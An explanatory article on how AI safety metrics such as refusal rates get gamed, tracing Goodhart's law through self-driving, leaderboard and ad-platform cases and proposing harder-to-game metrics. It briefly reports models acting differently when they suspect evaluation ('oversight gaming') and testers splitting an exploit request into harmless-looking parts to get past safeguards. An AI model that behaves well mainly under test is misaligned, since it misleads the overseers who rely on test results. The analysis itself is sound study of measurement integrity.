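# Gaming of AI Safety Metrics: Warning Indicators and Integrity Audits

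## What safety metrics are and why they get gamed

A safety metric is any number that an organisation reports as evidence of how much harm an AI system causes or how well a safeguard works. The organisation whose system or safeguards the number describes is the measured organisation. One common safety metric is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines to help with. In a typical example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published in the days before the company released GPT-6 Astra, reports how often the model refused jailbreaks that sought help with cyberattacks. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get round a model's training to refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

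A convincing safety figure, such as that 91.5%, can help a company launch a product. OpenAI had just rated Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber abilities under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules on which safeguards a dangerous model needs. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen protections, and it cited the better refusals among the safeguards that made release acceptable. Anthropic likewise says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology let it offer Fable to everyone.

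Outsiders rely on these figures too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers among the people who need to know whether promised safeguards exist. Most can't check, because the details are confidential and take expertise to read. Customers also dislike being refused. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and says the safeguards are as robust as before. That may well be true, but although customers will notice fairly quickly whether they are blocked less often, they have almost no way to find out whether the safeguards still hold except by trusting a reported metric.

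### From a harm to a published number

Measuring a real-world harm and reporting it as a percentage involves several decisions. Anthropic's "harmless response rate", its version of the refusal rate, is a good example. It comes from the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (a system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model).

1. The harm itself. People get hurt because a model helped somebody hurt them, or helped them hurt themselves. Nobody can observe this in time to decide on a release.
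2. The definition. Anthropic counts a response as harmless if it did not facilitate the harm that the prompt asked for. A safe redirection passes as well as a flat refusal.
3. The test sample. Anthropic uses single messages in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Other choices give other numbers: OpenAI builds one of its test sets around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.
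4. The scoring. Anthropic grades strictly on purpose. In one scenario the model declined to name an injection dose and then explained in some detail how to make an injection safer. The grading flagged many responses of this sort even though they actively discouraged drug use. A more lenient grader would have passed them, and the rate would have gone up with no change in the model.
5. The published number. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% when testers reached it through the API, the interface for software developers, with no added instructions. On the consumer site claude.ai, where a system prompt gives the model standing safety instructions, it scored 99.53%.

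The last step, choosing which results to publish, can alone reverse the impression readers get. Fable 5.1's failure rate is about eleven times higher in the API than on claude.ai. The model ranks last of five Claude models in the API results but is a hundredth of a point behind the leader in the claude.ai results. Anthropic published both sets of results, but a company could publish only the flattering set, label it correctly, and say nothing false. Neither failure rate is the one users encounter, because Anthropic ran the tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production.

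Metric definitions also change between releases. In an earlier system card, OpenAI checked whether a model's output broke its policies. For Astra, it also checks the model's actions, and it cautions that readers should generally not compare scores across cards because policies, graders and datasets change too much.

All of this is ordinary measurement and not a sign of bad faith, but it matters because the same company usually controls every step. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 in-house. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) proposes "non-corruptibility" as a property to look for in a metric, and asks who can change the data or manipulate the metric. For most refusal rates, the organisation that benefits from a high rate can do so.

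### What Goodhart and Campbell observed

The worry is older than AI. In the early 1970s central banks began to use monetary targets. Each tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had moved most steadily with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the measures the banks had chosen as targets fared worst. At a conference in Sydney that year the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it in order to control something. His later account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper theory.

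Goodhart's law originally made a narrower claim than people usually assume. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that it concerns real regularities that hold only under the institutions in place when somebody collected the data. Suppose that past models with higher refusal rates were misused less. That relationship formed when little depended on the refusal rate, and it may not hold once launches depend on it. Goodhart adds that authorities that set a target also want to show that they have met it, so they may overlook manipulation by the people they regulate. A government or large customer that has picked a refusal threshold has the same incentive.

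Campbell's law, formulated by the American social scientist Donald Campbell, holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more "corruption pressures" the indicator attracts and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the law in full. In an earlier experiment in Texarkana, in the United States, schools hired outside contractors to teach children who had fallen behind and paid them according to each child's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the final test.

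According to Manheim, Campbell studied participants who exploit a metric, while Goodhart noticed that an inference stops working when the rules change. The version most people now know as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", blurs the two ideas. It comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote it in 1997.

### Four ways a metric and its goal come apart

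Manheim and Garrabrant sort these failures into four mechanisms. In their set-up, a metric, M, stands in for a goal, G, that nobody can act on directly. A "regulator" keeps only the options for which M reaches some threshold. The regulator could be a government or a developer's own team deciding which version of a model to ship.

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest kind. The metric equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high score means selecting partly for luck. Suppose a team trains many versions of a model, their true refusal rates vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the test adds random error of the same size. If both follow a normal distribution, a version that scores four points above average is, on expectation, only two points better than average. This gap appears even when nobody has done anything wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant say the effect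 occurs with every inexact metric.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into territory where the old relationship no longer holds. Their illustration is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for. A refusal rate may track misuse quite well between 60% and 95%. Close to 100% the model turns away nearly everything that looks harmful, and the misuse that remains comes more and more from requests that look innocent, which the test does not contain. External testers of Fable 5.1 worked in roughly that territory, as Anthropic reports. They split the job of writing a software exploit into small requests that each seemed defensive or educational, and the model answered them, although the safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective. In four of ten such sessions the testers ended up with a working exploit, in each case with help from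 a second, weaker model. (Anthropic's policy allows the individual requests, and the company expects weaker models could do about as well unaided, so the practical damage here is probably small.)

Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the relationship between a metric and what it is meant to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who trusts a wind model and builds so many windmills that they change the wind. The same thing can happen to a refusal test if its grader searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that". Models that withhold dangerous detail usually produce such phrases, so the phrases are a fair sign of withholding. But if an engineer then trains the model to open with a firm refusal, perhaps just to make its answers clearer, the phrases appear whether or not the detail follows. Fable 5.1 had a mild tendency to decline the explicit request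 and then give related operational detail. Anthropic's strict grading caught this tendency, which a search for phrases would have missed.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. For example, a large customer might buy only models that refuse at least 95% of its harmful test prompts. A developer who wants the sale trains on its best guess at those prompts. The score rises, but the model handles all other harmful requests as it did before. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "cobra effect" for cases in which the incentive itself invites this kind of gaming. The name comes from a story, possibly apocryphal, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

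Only the adversarial variant requires intent, and even then the developer only has to want the sale, not to deceive anyone. Manheim notes that employees who work under a metric may defeat its purpose without meaning to. Regressional and extremal effects follow from selection alone, and a causal effect can follow from an honest mistake about what causes what. But a party with a motive can exploit any of these effects. For example, a developer exploits the regressional effect if it tests thirty versions and publishes the luckiest score, knowing that a retest would lower it.

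### Gaming, error, invalidity and fraud

Gaming means improving a metric in ways that do not reduce the risk it stands for, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. A misleadingly good number can have other causes, which call for different remedies.

Some misleading results are plain errors. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's published results on HealthBench, a health benchmark, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. It recorded the correction in a public change log. Honest mistakes should sometimes overstate a model's results and sometimes understate them. If a company's mistakes all make its model look better, chance doesn't explain the pattern. The cause need not be dishonesty, since people tend to recheck disappointing results and accept pleasing ones.

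A metric can also be flawed from the start, without anyone gaming it, if it lacks construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. For example, refusals of single chat messages are weak evidence about an AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions through software tools with limited human direction. Manheim treats specifying a good metric and stopping people from gaming it as separate problems, which seems right, because stricter policing doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

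Fraud, roughly, requires a statement that someone knows is false, such as an invented test result. Publishing only the 99.53%, with an accurate label, would not be fraud, but it could still give readers the wrong idea about the API. Much gaming is of this second kind, where every sentence in the report can be true.

AI systems can also game safety metrics, as organisations do. OpenAI uses the term "oversight gaming" for cases in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the intended meaning of the test result. An organisation can game any step from the metric's definition to the press release, but a model answering test prompts can usually alter only its own behaviour, for example by being more careful when it suspects a test. This may mislead the developer itself. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2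 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic thinks this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Both kinds of gaming can occur together, since a developer that trains hard towards a test may produce a model that behaves well mainly in tests. Developers know about the problem. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, has a section on the risks of contamination or "Goodharting" in training.

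### Anti-gaming indicators and metric-integrity audits

An anti-gaming indicator is a second measurement, read beside a safety metric, that changes when somebody games the metric. The easiest way to raise a refusal rate is to make a model refuse more of everything, so a natural indicator is the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model turns down. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports over-refusal of 0% through the API and 0.34% on claude.ai. The harmless response rate was nearly five points higher on claude.ai, so blanket refusal does not explain the gain, at least on Anthropic's own prompts. The over-refusal rate would not change if a developer had trained on the harmful test prompts, but a different comparison helps detect that. In its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to generate training data. A much lower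 refusal rate on that half would suggest that Astra had learned little more than how to resist one particular attacker.

A metric-integrity audit examines whether an organisation defined, collected, calculated and presented a reported metric as it claims. It is narrower than the "frontier AI auditing" that Brundage and colleagues propose, which covers a company's safety and security claims in general and also judges its practices against outside standards. They too want auditors to attend to construct validity and protect their criteria against gaming.

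Neither "anti-gaming indicator" nor "metric-integrity audit" appears to be a standard term. Developers already publish over-refusal rates without calling them indicators, and the audit combines three established practices. For the 94.67% figure, a data-quality audit would check that no stored prompts, responses or grades were missing or altered, then recount. A benchmark validity review would assess whether single messages in 16 policy areas resemble the misuse that people worry about. Assurance, in the accountant's sense, would end with an independent party stating in writing how far outsiders can rely on the figure as described, and how much of that conclusion depends on the company's own statements.

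## How organisations can improve a safety score without reducing risk

Every decision in measuring and reporting harm gives an organisation a chance to improve its safety score without making its system safer. The organisation can redefine what counts as a harmful event, test a different system from the one it releases, train the system on the test, report only the best of many runs, choose a lenient grader, leave incidents out of the count, or change the pass mark after seeing the result.

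Much of the useful evidence comes from the neighbouring fields of driverless cars, chatbot leaderboards and online advertising, where outsiders eventually learned how scores were produced through public filings, scraped data and internal company documents. Outsiders seldom see how a refusal rate is produced.

### Redefining the event

The easiest way for an organisation to lower a count of safety events is to count fewer of them. California left companies testing self-driving cars free to do this for about a decade. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required every company testing on public roads to report each year how many miles the cars drove themselves and how often they "disengaged", meaning that the software gave up control or the safety driver took over. The companies compiled these figures themselves, yet according to Claims Journal (2020) they were the only standardised measure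 of the technology that the American public had.

According to MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019), each company decided for itself what counted as a disengagement and what it needed to report. Companies with good figures advertised them. Waymo (2019) announced that its disengagement rate had fallen 50%, to one per 11,017 miles, and wrote that the reports helped the state understand how well a self-driving car does its job.

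In July 2018, Apple began reporting only "important disengagements", which its filing, as quoted by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, defined as those that "might have resulted in a safety-related event" or a traffic violation. Apple counted 28 of them in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles. MacRumors reported that the figure on the full data was one every 1.1 miles. The new figure is about 1,800 times better, which is more than the cars themselves could have improved over a summer.

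Apple had a reasonable explanation. AppleInsider's *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage frequently by design, reveals letter to DMV* reports that Apple called its earlier counts "over-inclusive" and described its general approach as conservative, because the system could not yet cope with all conditions. A driver who takes over in good time near roadworks has not necessarily revealed a danger. Apple also announced the change, so an attentive outsider could see the break in the series. But it stopped disclosing the ordinary disengagements, so nobody outside could work out how much of the change came from better cars. If Apple had kept publishing both counts, readers would have lost no information. I would call this a documented redefinition and leave open whether Apple meant to flatter itself.

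Pressure to lower a disengagement count can also make testing more dangerous. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a US Department of Transportation study, found that human drivers initiated 86% of disengagements in the 2022 and 2023 filings, sometimes as a precaution. A company can therefore lower its count by telling its drivers to wait a little longer before they take the wheel, which raises the risk.

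This is only a possibility, and it would be hard to detect from the filings. The DMV had supplied no standard categories of cause, and only 4% of the reports carried a distinct description of what went wrong. Khan and colleagues also review an earlier study of 159,840 disengagements, whose researchers excluded about 147,000 because the two companies that filed them had logged every human intervention as "operator takeover". The DMV did get eight companies, including Waymo and Cruise, to clarify vague information in their 2017 reports, according to Consumer Watchdog.

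A company can also improve its score without changing the definition by choosing easier roads. Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* reports a complaint by Kyle Vogt of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, that firms curate their demonstration routes and avoid areas with cyclists and pedestrians to limit disengagements. Vogt was talking about competitors' demonstrations, so his complaint doesn't prove that anyone did the same for the state filings. But an outsider can't tell from a rate per mile whether a car had few disengagements because it drove carefully or because the roads were empty.

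By 2020 the industry had turned against the disengagement metric. Chris Urmson, a co-founder of the self-driving company Aurora, wrote that the numbers "mean little when there's no clear definition" of a disengagement, as MacDailyNews (2020) reports. Hawkins, in *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, wrote that the filings were a reminder of how little there was to measure these vehicles by.

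California eventually agreed. In the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department explains that it removed disengagement reporting because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report takeovers that respond to a malfunction or degradation of the driving system. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds data on hard braking and on vehicles that get stuck. The change removes a good deal of noise, and it should weaken the incentive to discourage cautious drivers. It does not remove the judgement call, though. Somebody still has to decide whether a driver took over because the system had malfunctioned, and that is close to the line Apple drew for itself in 2018. (An operator reporting violations by its AI agents would face the same temptation over what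 counts as a violation.)

### Testing a different system

An organisation can raise its score without changing the definition or the test by submitting something other than its product. The clearest documented case concerns capability scores, not safety scores. Chatbot Arena (also called LM Arena, and now Arena) is a public leaderboard where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A model scores highly when people prefer its answers.

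When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, its leaderboard entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the model that people could download. The leaderboard's operators wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the entry to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They also published more than 2,000 of the entry's head-to-head contests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the entry consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons. AiNews reports that when the operators then scored the public version, it ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

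Meta replied that it often explores several variants and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's defence that no rule specifically forbade customised entries and that the name included the word "Experimental". But readers had no indication that the result did not apply to the free model. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. His account warrants some caution because he was leaving to start a rival venture and harshly criticised Meta's AI operation, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* describes, but it is consistent with what the leaderboard's operators had already found.

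A developer could easily raise a model's safety score by testing it with a long list of safety instructions and every filter switched on, then selling access without them. The gap between Fable 5.1's results on the API and on claude.ai suggests how much this could hide. Outsiders usually see a model's name and a percentage, but one name can cover several versions, sets of instructions and filters, so the only way to check is to test what customers get.

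### Training on the test

A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to answer them. It can also train on similar material, which is milder and harder to object to. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They fine-tuned a model several times under a fixed training budget, varying the share of training examples that came from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. On ArenaHard, a test set in the style of the leaderboard, the model won 23.5% of its comparisons with no Arena data and 49.9% with 70% Arena data. Its performance on other tasks hardly improved.

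Arena's *Our Response* objects that ArenaHard is not the leaderboard. ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as the judge, while the leaderboard uses live voters. The objection is fair for claims about leaderboard rankings. But safety tests tend to be more like ArenaHard, often with fixed prompts and automated graders, so the experiment is, if anything, more relevant to them.

None of this shows that a particular company trained its model on test questions. Critics accused Meta of doing so with Llama 4, and Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led its generative AI work, replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that". VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs* includes his denial and his explanation that the uneven quality came from unfinished implementations. LeCun's remark does not contradict the denial, since it concerns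 switching models between benchmarks. Outsiders cannot distinguish a score gained by training on the test from an honest one until someone tests the model on new questions.

Meta did, however, prepare for a regulator's test in a different part of its business, according to a December 2025 Reuters investigation based on internal Meta documents and reprinted by Carrier Management (2025). In 2024, Japanese regulators were unhappy about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of them fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. It also noticed that the regulators were searching its Ad Library, a public database of the advertisements on its platforms, and treating the results as a "simple test" of how well it was tackling scams.

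Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names Japanese users typed into the library to find scams. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted apparently fraudulent advertisements from both the library and the platforms. By the end, they were finding fewer than 100 in a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent member of Japan's ruling party told a local outlet that fraudulent advertisements were already decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rule. Meta added the method to a "general global playbook" and built keyword lists for other countries to "mimic what regulators may search for". One stated aim was to make problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

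Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said it was disingenuous to suggest that the practice was misleading. He argued that Meta removes these advertisements from its systems altogether, so fewer scams in the library means fewer on the platform, and added that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater".

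Stone is right about each deleted advertisement, but the deletions make the search results a worse measure of how many scams remain. Suppose a country has 10,000 scam advertisements running and the regulators' usual searches find 500 of them. If Meta deletes those 500, the search results fall by 100% even though the total has fallen by only 5%. (These numbers are invented, and Reuters doesn't give figures that would establish the real proportion.) The searches had been informative because nobody had singled out the advertisements matching those search terms for removal. So this is largely gaming, with some real risk reduction, and I suspect that most gaming is similar.

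Meta also had a way to reduce the scams themselves, by verifying all advertisers. Its own tests in places that had made verification compulsory found that the rule immediately cut scam advertisements by as much as 29%. The documents estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost roughly $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of Meta's revenue, lost by turning some advertisers away. Stone replied that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other tools.

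Even a real fall in scam advertisements in one country can overstate the overall reduction in harm. After Taiwan made verification compulsory, its digital ministry reported a 96% drop in advertisements for investment scams, which it credited to this and other measures. But Meta's analysts found that the company's systems then showed the blocked advertisements more often to people in other countries, which moved the harm there, according to one document. A Taiwanese regulator would see a real improvement and have no reason to look at other countries' figures.

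### Reporting the best of many runs

Selective reporting needs no change to the test or the model, only several attempts and a choice about which to publish. Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model, all equally safe. Each fails on 10% of harmful prompts, and the developer tests each one on 400 prompts. A variant will fail 40 times on average, but luck moves the count up or down. The standard error of the measured failure rate is

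√(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

With ten independent results from a roughly normal distribution, the lowest falls on average 1.54 standard errors below the mean. The best of the ten variants will therefore show a failure rate of about

10 − (1.54 × 1.5) = 7.7%.

The developer releases that variant and accurately reports its test score of 7.7%. A customer will conclude that the model fails nearly a quarter less often than it does, because the variant's expected failure rate on fresh prompts is still 10%.

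The table gives the average result for the luckiest variant when every variant truly fails 10% of the time.

| Variants tested | Best result, 400 prompts each | Best result, 4,000 prompts each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 8.3% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 9.3% |
| 27 | 7.0% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 6.6% | 8.9% |

The first few extra attempts produce most of the improvement in the score, and a longer test makes that improvement much smaller. The improvement matters most near a pass mark. If a buyer requires a measured failure rate below 8%, a single variant has about a one in thirteen chance of passing the 400-prompt test, while the best of ten has a slightly better than even chance.

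The calculation treats the ten results as independent, but variants tested on the same 400 prompts share some of their random variation. If half of that variation is common to all ten, the best result is about 8.4% instead. The calculation also assumes that the variants are equally safe. Real variants differ, so a developer who picks the best score is partly picking a safer model, which is what testing is for. An outsider can't tell from the published figure how much of a good score comes from chance and how much from a safer model. The report will show one result, perhaps with a margin of error calculated as if there had been only one test.

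The main dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which again concerns capability scores, was whether this happens on a large scale. Singh and colleagues combined data on two million Chatbot Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that some providers could privately test many unnamed variants without having to publish the scores. In the run-up to Llama 4, Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard, or 43 including the leaderboard for vision models. Google had ten. The researchers could not see how the private variants scored, so the benefit to Meta is not well documented, even though the number of attempts is.

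To estimate the benefit of submitting several versions of a model, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B under different names. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which makes these models and competes on the leaderboard, as the paper states.

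Arena disputes much of this. It says that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024, that every provider may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that Cohere itself had tested nine in 2025. The scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so Arena regards the gap as ordinary noise. It is, but a provider who can pick the higher score still benefits from it. Arena also stressed that it publishes only the score of the model that a provider releases. Willison found this disappointing because it does not address providers who test dozens of models and release the highest scorer.

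Arena has the better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. A technical rebuttal, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that such numbers depend almost entirely on the assumed differences between variants, and that the simulation does not separate choosing a better model from choosing a luckier score. Arena estimates that luck alone adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

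Arena adds that even this fades, because new users keep voting after the release. It promised that if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark scores as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. This is a good solution for a leaderboard, but it's of little help with a refusal rate in a system card. That rate normally comes from a fixed set of prompts and stays as published, so no new data corrects for luck.

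### Lenient graders, missing incidents and moved pass marks

A developer can lower a model's reported failure rate by choosing a more lenient grader. Suppose a model gives 400 answers to harmful prompts. A strict grader flags 40 of them (10%) because they contain some usable detail, while a lenient one flags only the 25 (6.25%) that contain full instructions. A developer who tries both and keeps the lenient one can defend the choice, since strict graders do flag some harmless answers. An outsider who sees only the final rate would not notice the choice of grader, but one who compares two releases might see a sudden improvement and a note that the grader had changed. The Llama 4 entry is a related real case, in which a model was fitted to the known preferences of its graders, the leaderboard's voters.

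Once a system is in use, organisations often count incidents instead of test failures, and the easiest way to lower that count is to receive or record fewer reports. A company can make the complaint form hard to find, close cases as "unconfirmed" or file ten related incidents as one. Apple's 2018 filing is a documented example of leaving events out, although Apple did it openly. Hidden omissions would be hard to spot. The 50% fall in user reports that Stone cites may well reflect fewer scams, but it would look the same if people had given up on reporting them or if the report button had become harder to find. Reuters does not report that Meta did anything of the kind, but a count of complaints isn't enough to rule it out.

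Finally, an organisation can change the pass mark. Suppose a developer promises to release a model only if it fails on less than 5% of harmful prompts, and the model fails on 23 out of 400, or 5.75%. The developer could raise the limit to 6% and explain that the old one was arbitrary, which is probably true. It could also keep the limit but change what meeting it means. The 95% margin of error around 5.75% runs from about 3.5% to 8%, so the developer could call the result "statistically consistent" with its 5% limit. Under that reading, a smaller test makes the limit easier to meet because the margin is wider. Apple's new reporting threshold was a similar change, but it affected which events were counted, not how many were acceptable. Outsiders can compare the old and new versions if the developer published its limit before the test, but otherwise they will see only that the model passed.

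An organisation can also combine these methods. For the ten variants with a true failure rate of 10%, publishing only the best result lowers the reported rate to 7.7%. A grader that accepts three in ten of the flagged answers lowers it further to 5.4%. Raising the limit from 5% to 6% then turns that result into a pass, although the model still gives harmful answers 10% of the time.

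## Choosing safety metrics that are harder to game

Regulators, large customers and developers' own safety teams can make much of this gaming harder when they commission a safety metric, before anyone runs a test. They have to decide what the test should measure, which opposite failure to measure alongside it, how much the organisation being tested may know in advance, and what result counts as a pass.

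### Checking what the test measures

A test that doesn't track safety can mislead people even if nobody games it. Ren, Basart and colleagues named one version of this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024). They compared models' scores on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) with the models' general capabilities and found that the two often rise together. On such a benchmark, a developer can raise the "safety" score by training a more capable model, then advertise the gain without having done any safety work.

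Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined in *Safety, or Just Capability?* whether one safety benchmark for AI agents can stand in for another when a developer chooses a model. They ran up to 22 models from nine developers through four benchmarks. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether each record is unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent follows malicious instructions planted in the material its tools return. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks with several steps. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their individual scores are mostly of historical interest, but the weaknesses in the scoring rules don't depend on the age of the models.

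The researchers also measured each model's general knowledge with two exam-style tests, MMLU and GPQA. They compared rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is +1 when the models rank in the same order on two tests, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

The link with knowledge depended on the metric. MMLU scores correlated at +0.71 with "balanced accuracy" on R-Judge, which averages the share of unsafe records a model catches and the share of safe records it clears, but at only +0.16 with the share of safe records alone. Outside the four benchmarks, more knowledgeable models did better at ordinary retail tasks (+0.60) but hardly any better at resisting jailbreaks (+0.08). They did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44), although this correlation weakened to −0.16 once the researchers had data on 40 models.

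Safetywashing, or presenting capability gains as safety progress, is a concern for some metrics but not others, so anyone choosing a metric has to check whether it applies. A test whose scores correlate strongly with general capability can still be worth keeping, since a model needs knowledge to recognise danger. But a better score in the next release is then weak evidence that anybody worked on safety.

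The three benchmarks that most models completed also ranked the same 18 models very differently. Each model in this table came first on one measure. All the scales run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Model | R-Judge, safe records cleared | R-Judge, balanced accuracy | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
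| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.89 |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm, yet it labelled nearly every safe record on R-Judge as unsafe. One possible reason is that AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Incompetence can't fully explain the result, because Mistral-Nemo did slightly worse on GPQA and scored only 0.35 on AgentHarm. The benchmarks test different behaviour, so Wang and colleagues don't treat the disagreement as a fault in any of them. It becomes a problem when someone presents one benchmark's score as a measure of overall safety.

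AgentHarm seems to measure a real trait of models. After the researchers adjusted for general knowledge, its scores correlated at +0.72 with those from a separate jailbreak test across 19 models (95% interval +0.17 to +0.97). Both tests score whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so a good AgentHarm result is decent evidence that a model refuses them, but not much evidence about anything else.

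Correlations from a handful of models can be misleading. Researchers who compared seven models thought they had found a trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02, and a quarter of random seven-model samples from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

### Trying to game the metric before adopting it

Manheim recommends "pre-gaming", which means imagining how people would cheat a proposed metric before anyone relies on it. With AI tests there is a cheap way to begin, which is to score a program that exercises no judgement at all. Wang and colleagues did this for R-Judge, whose headline number is called F1. It combines precision (the share of the records a model calls unsafe that really are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe records it catches):

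F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1. Its precision is the share of unsafe records in the test, which is 52.7% for R-Judge, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results had a lower F1, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Whoever assembles the test can also raise the program's F1 by including a larger share of unsafe records. If 90% of the records were unsafe, its F1 would be 0.95. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.5 for any mix of safe and unsafe records.

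Pre-gaming should also cover answers that a scorer can't use. In the InjecAgent runs, the share of usable answers ranged from 38.7% to 100% depending on the model, and the main score left out the rest. Suppose an agent gives usable answers to 116 of 300 attacks and falls for 29 of those 116. Its resistance rate is 75% if the tester drops the unusable answers, 90% if they count as safe, and 29% if they count as failures. Wang and colleagues calculated results under both of the last two rules. A metric's definition should include a rule for unusable answers, because otherwise somebody will choose one after seeing the results.

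Some tests are also too easy to be worth gaming. When the researchers used a single well-known jailbreak, 11 of 22 models refused every request, so the test couldn't be used to tell which of the 11 was safest. A company could still cite its perfect score on that test for years. When the researchers averaged results over three jailbreaks, no model had a perfect score.

Even a hard, valid test can leave out how often people make a request and how bad a harmful answer would be. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied wholly or mainly on pass–fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. For each kind of harmful request, the researchers suggest multiplying the share that a model fails to refuse by that kind's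 share of real queries. The table applies their formula to their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Requests not refused, per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

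(The paper prints different results for violence and sexual content, but they don't follow from its own formula.)

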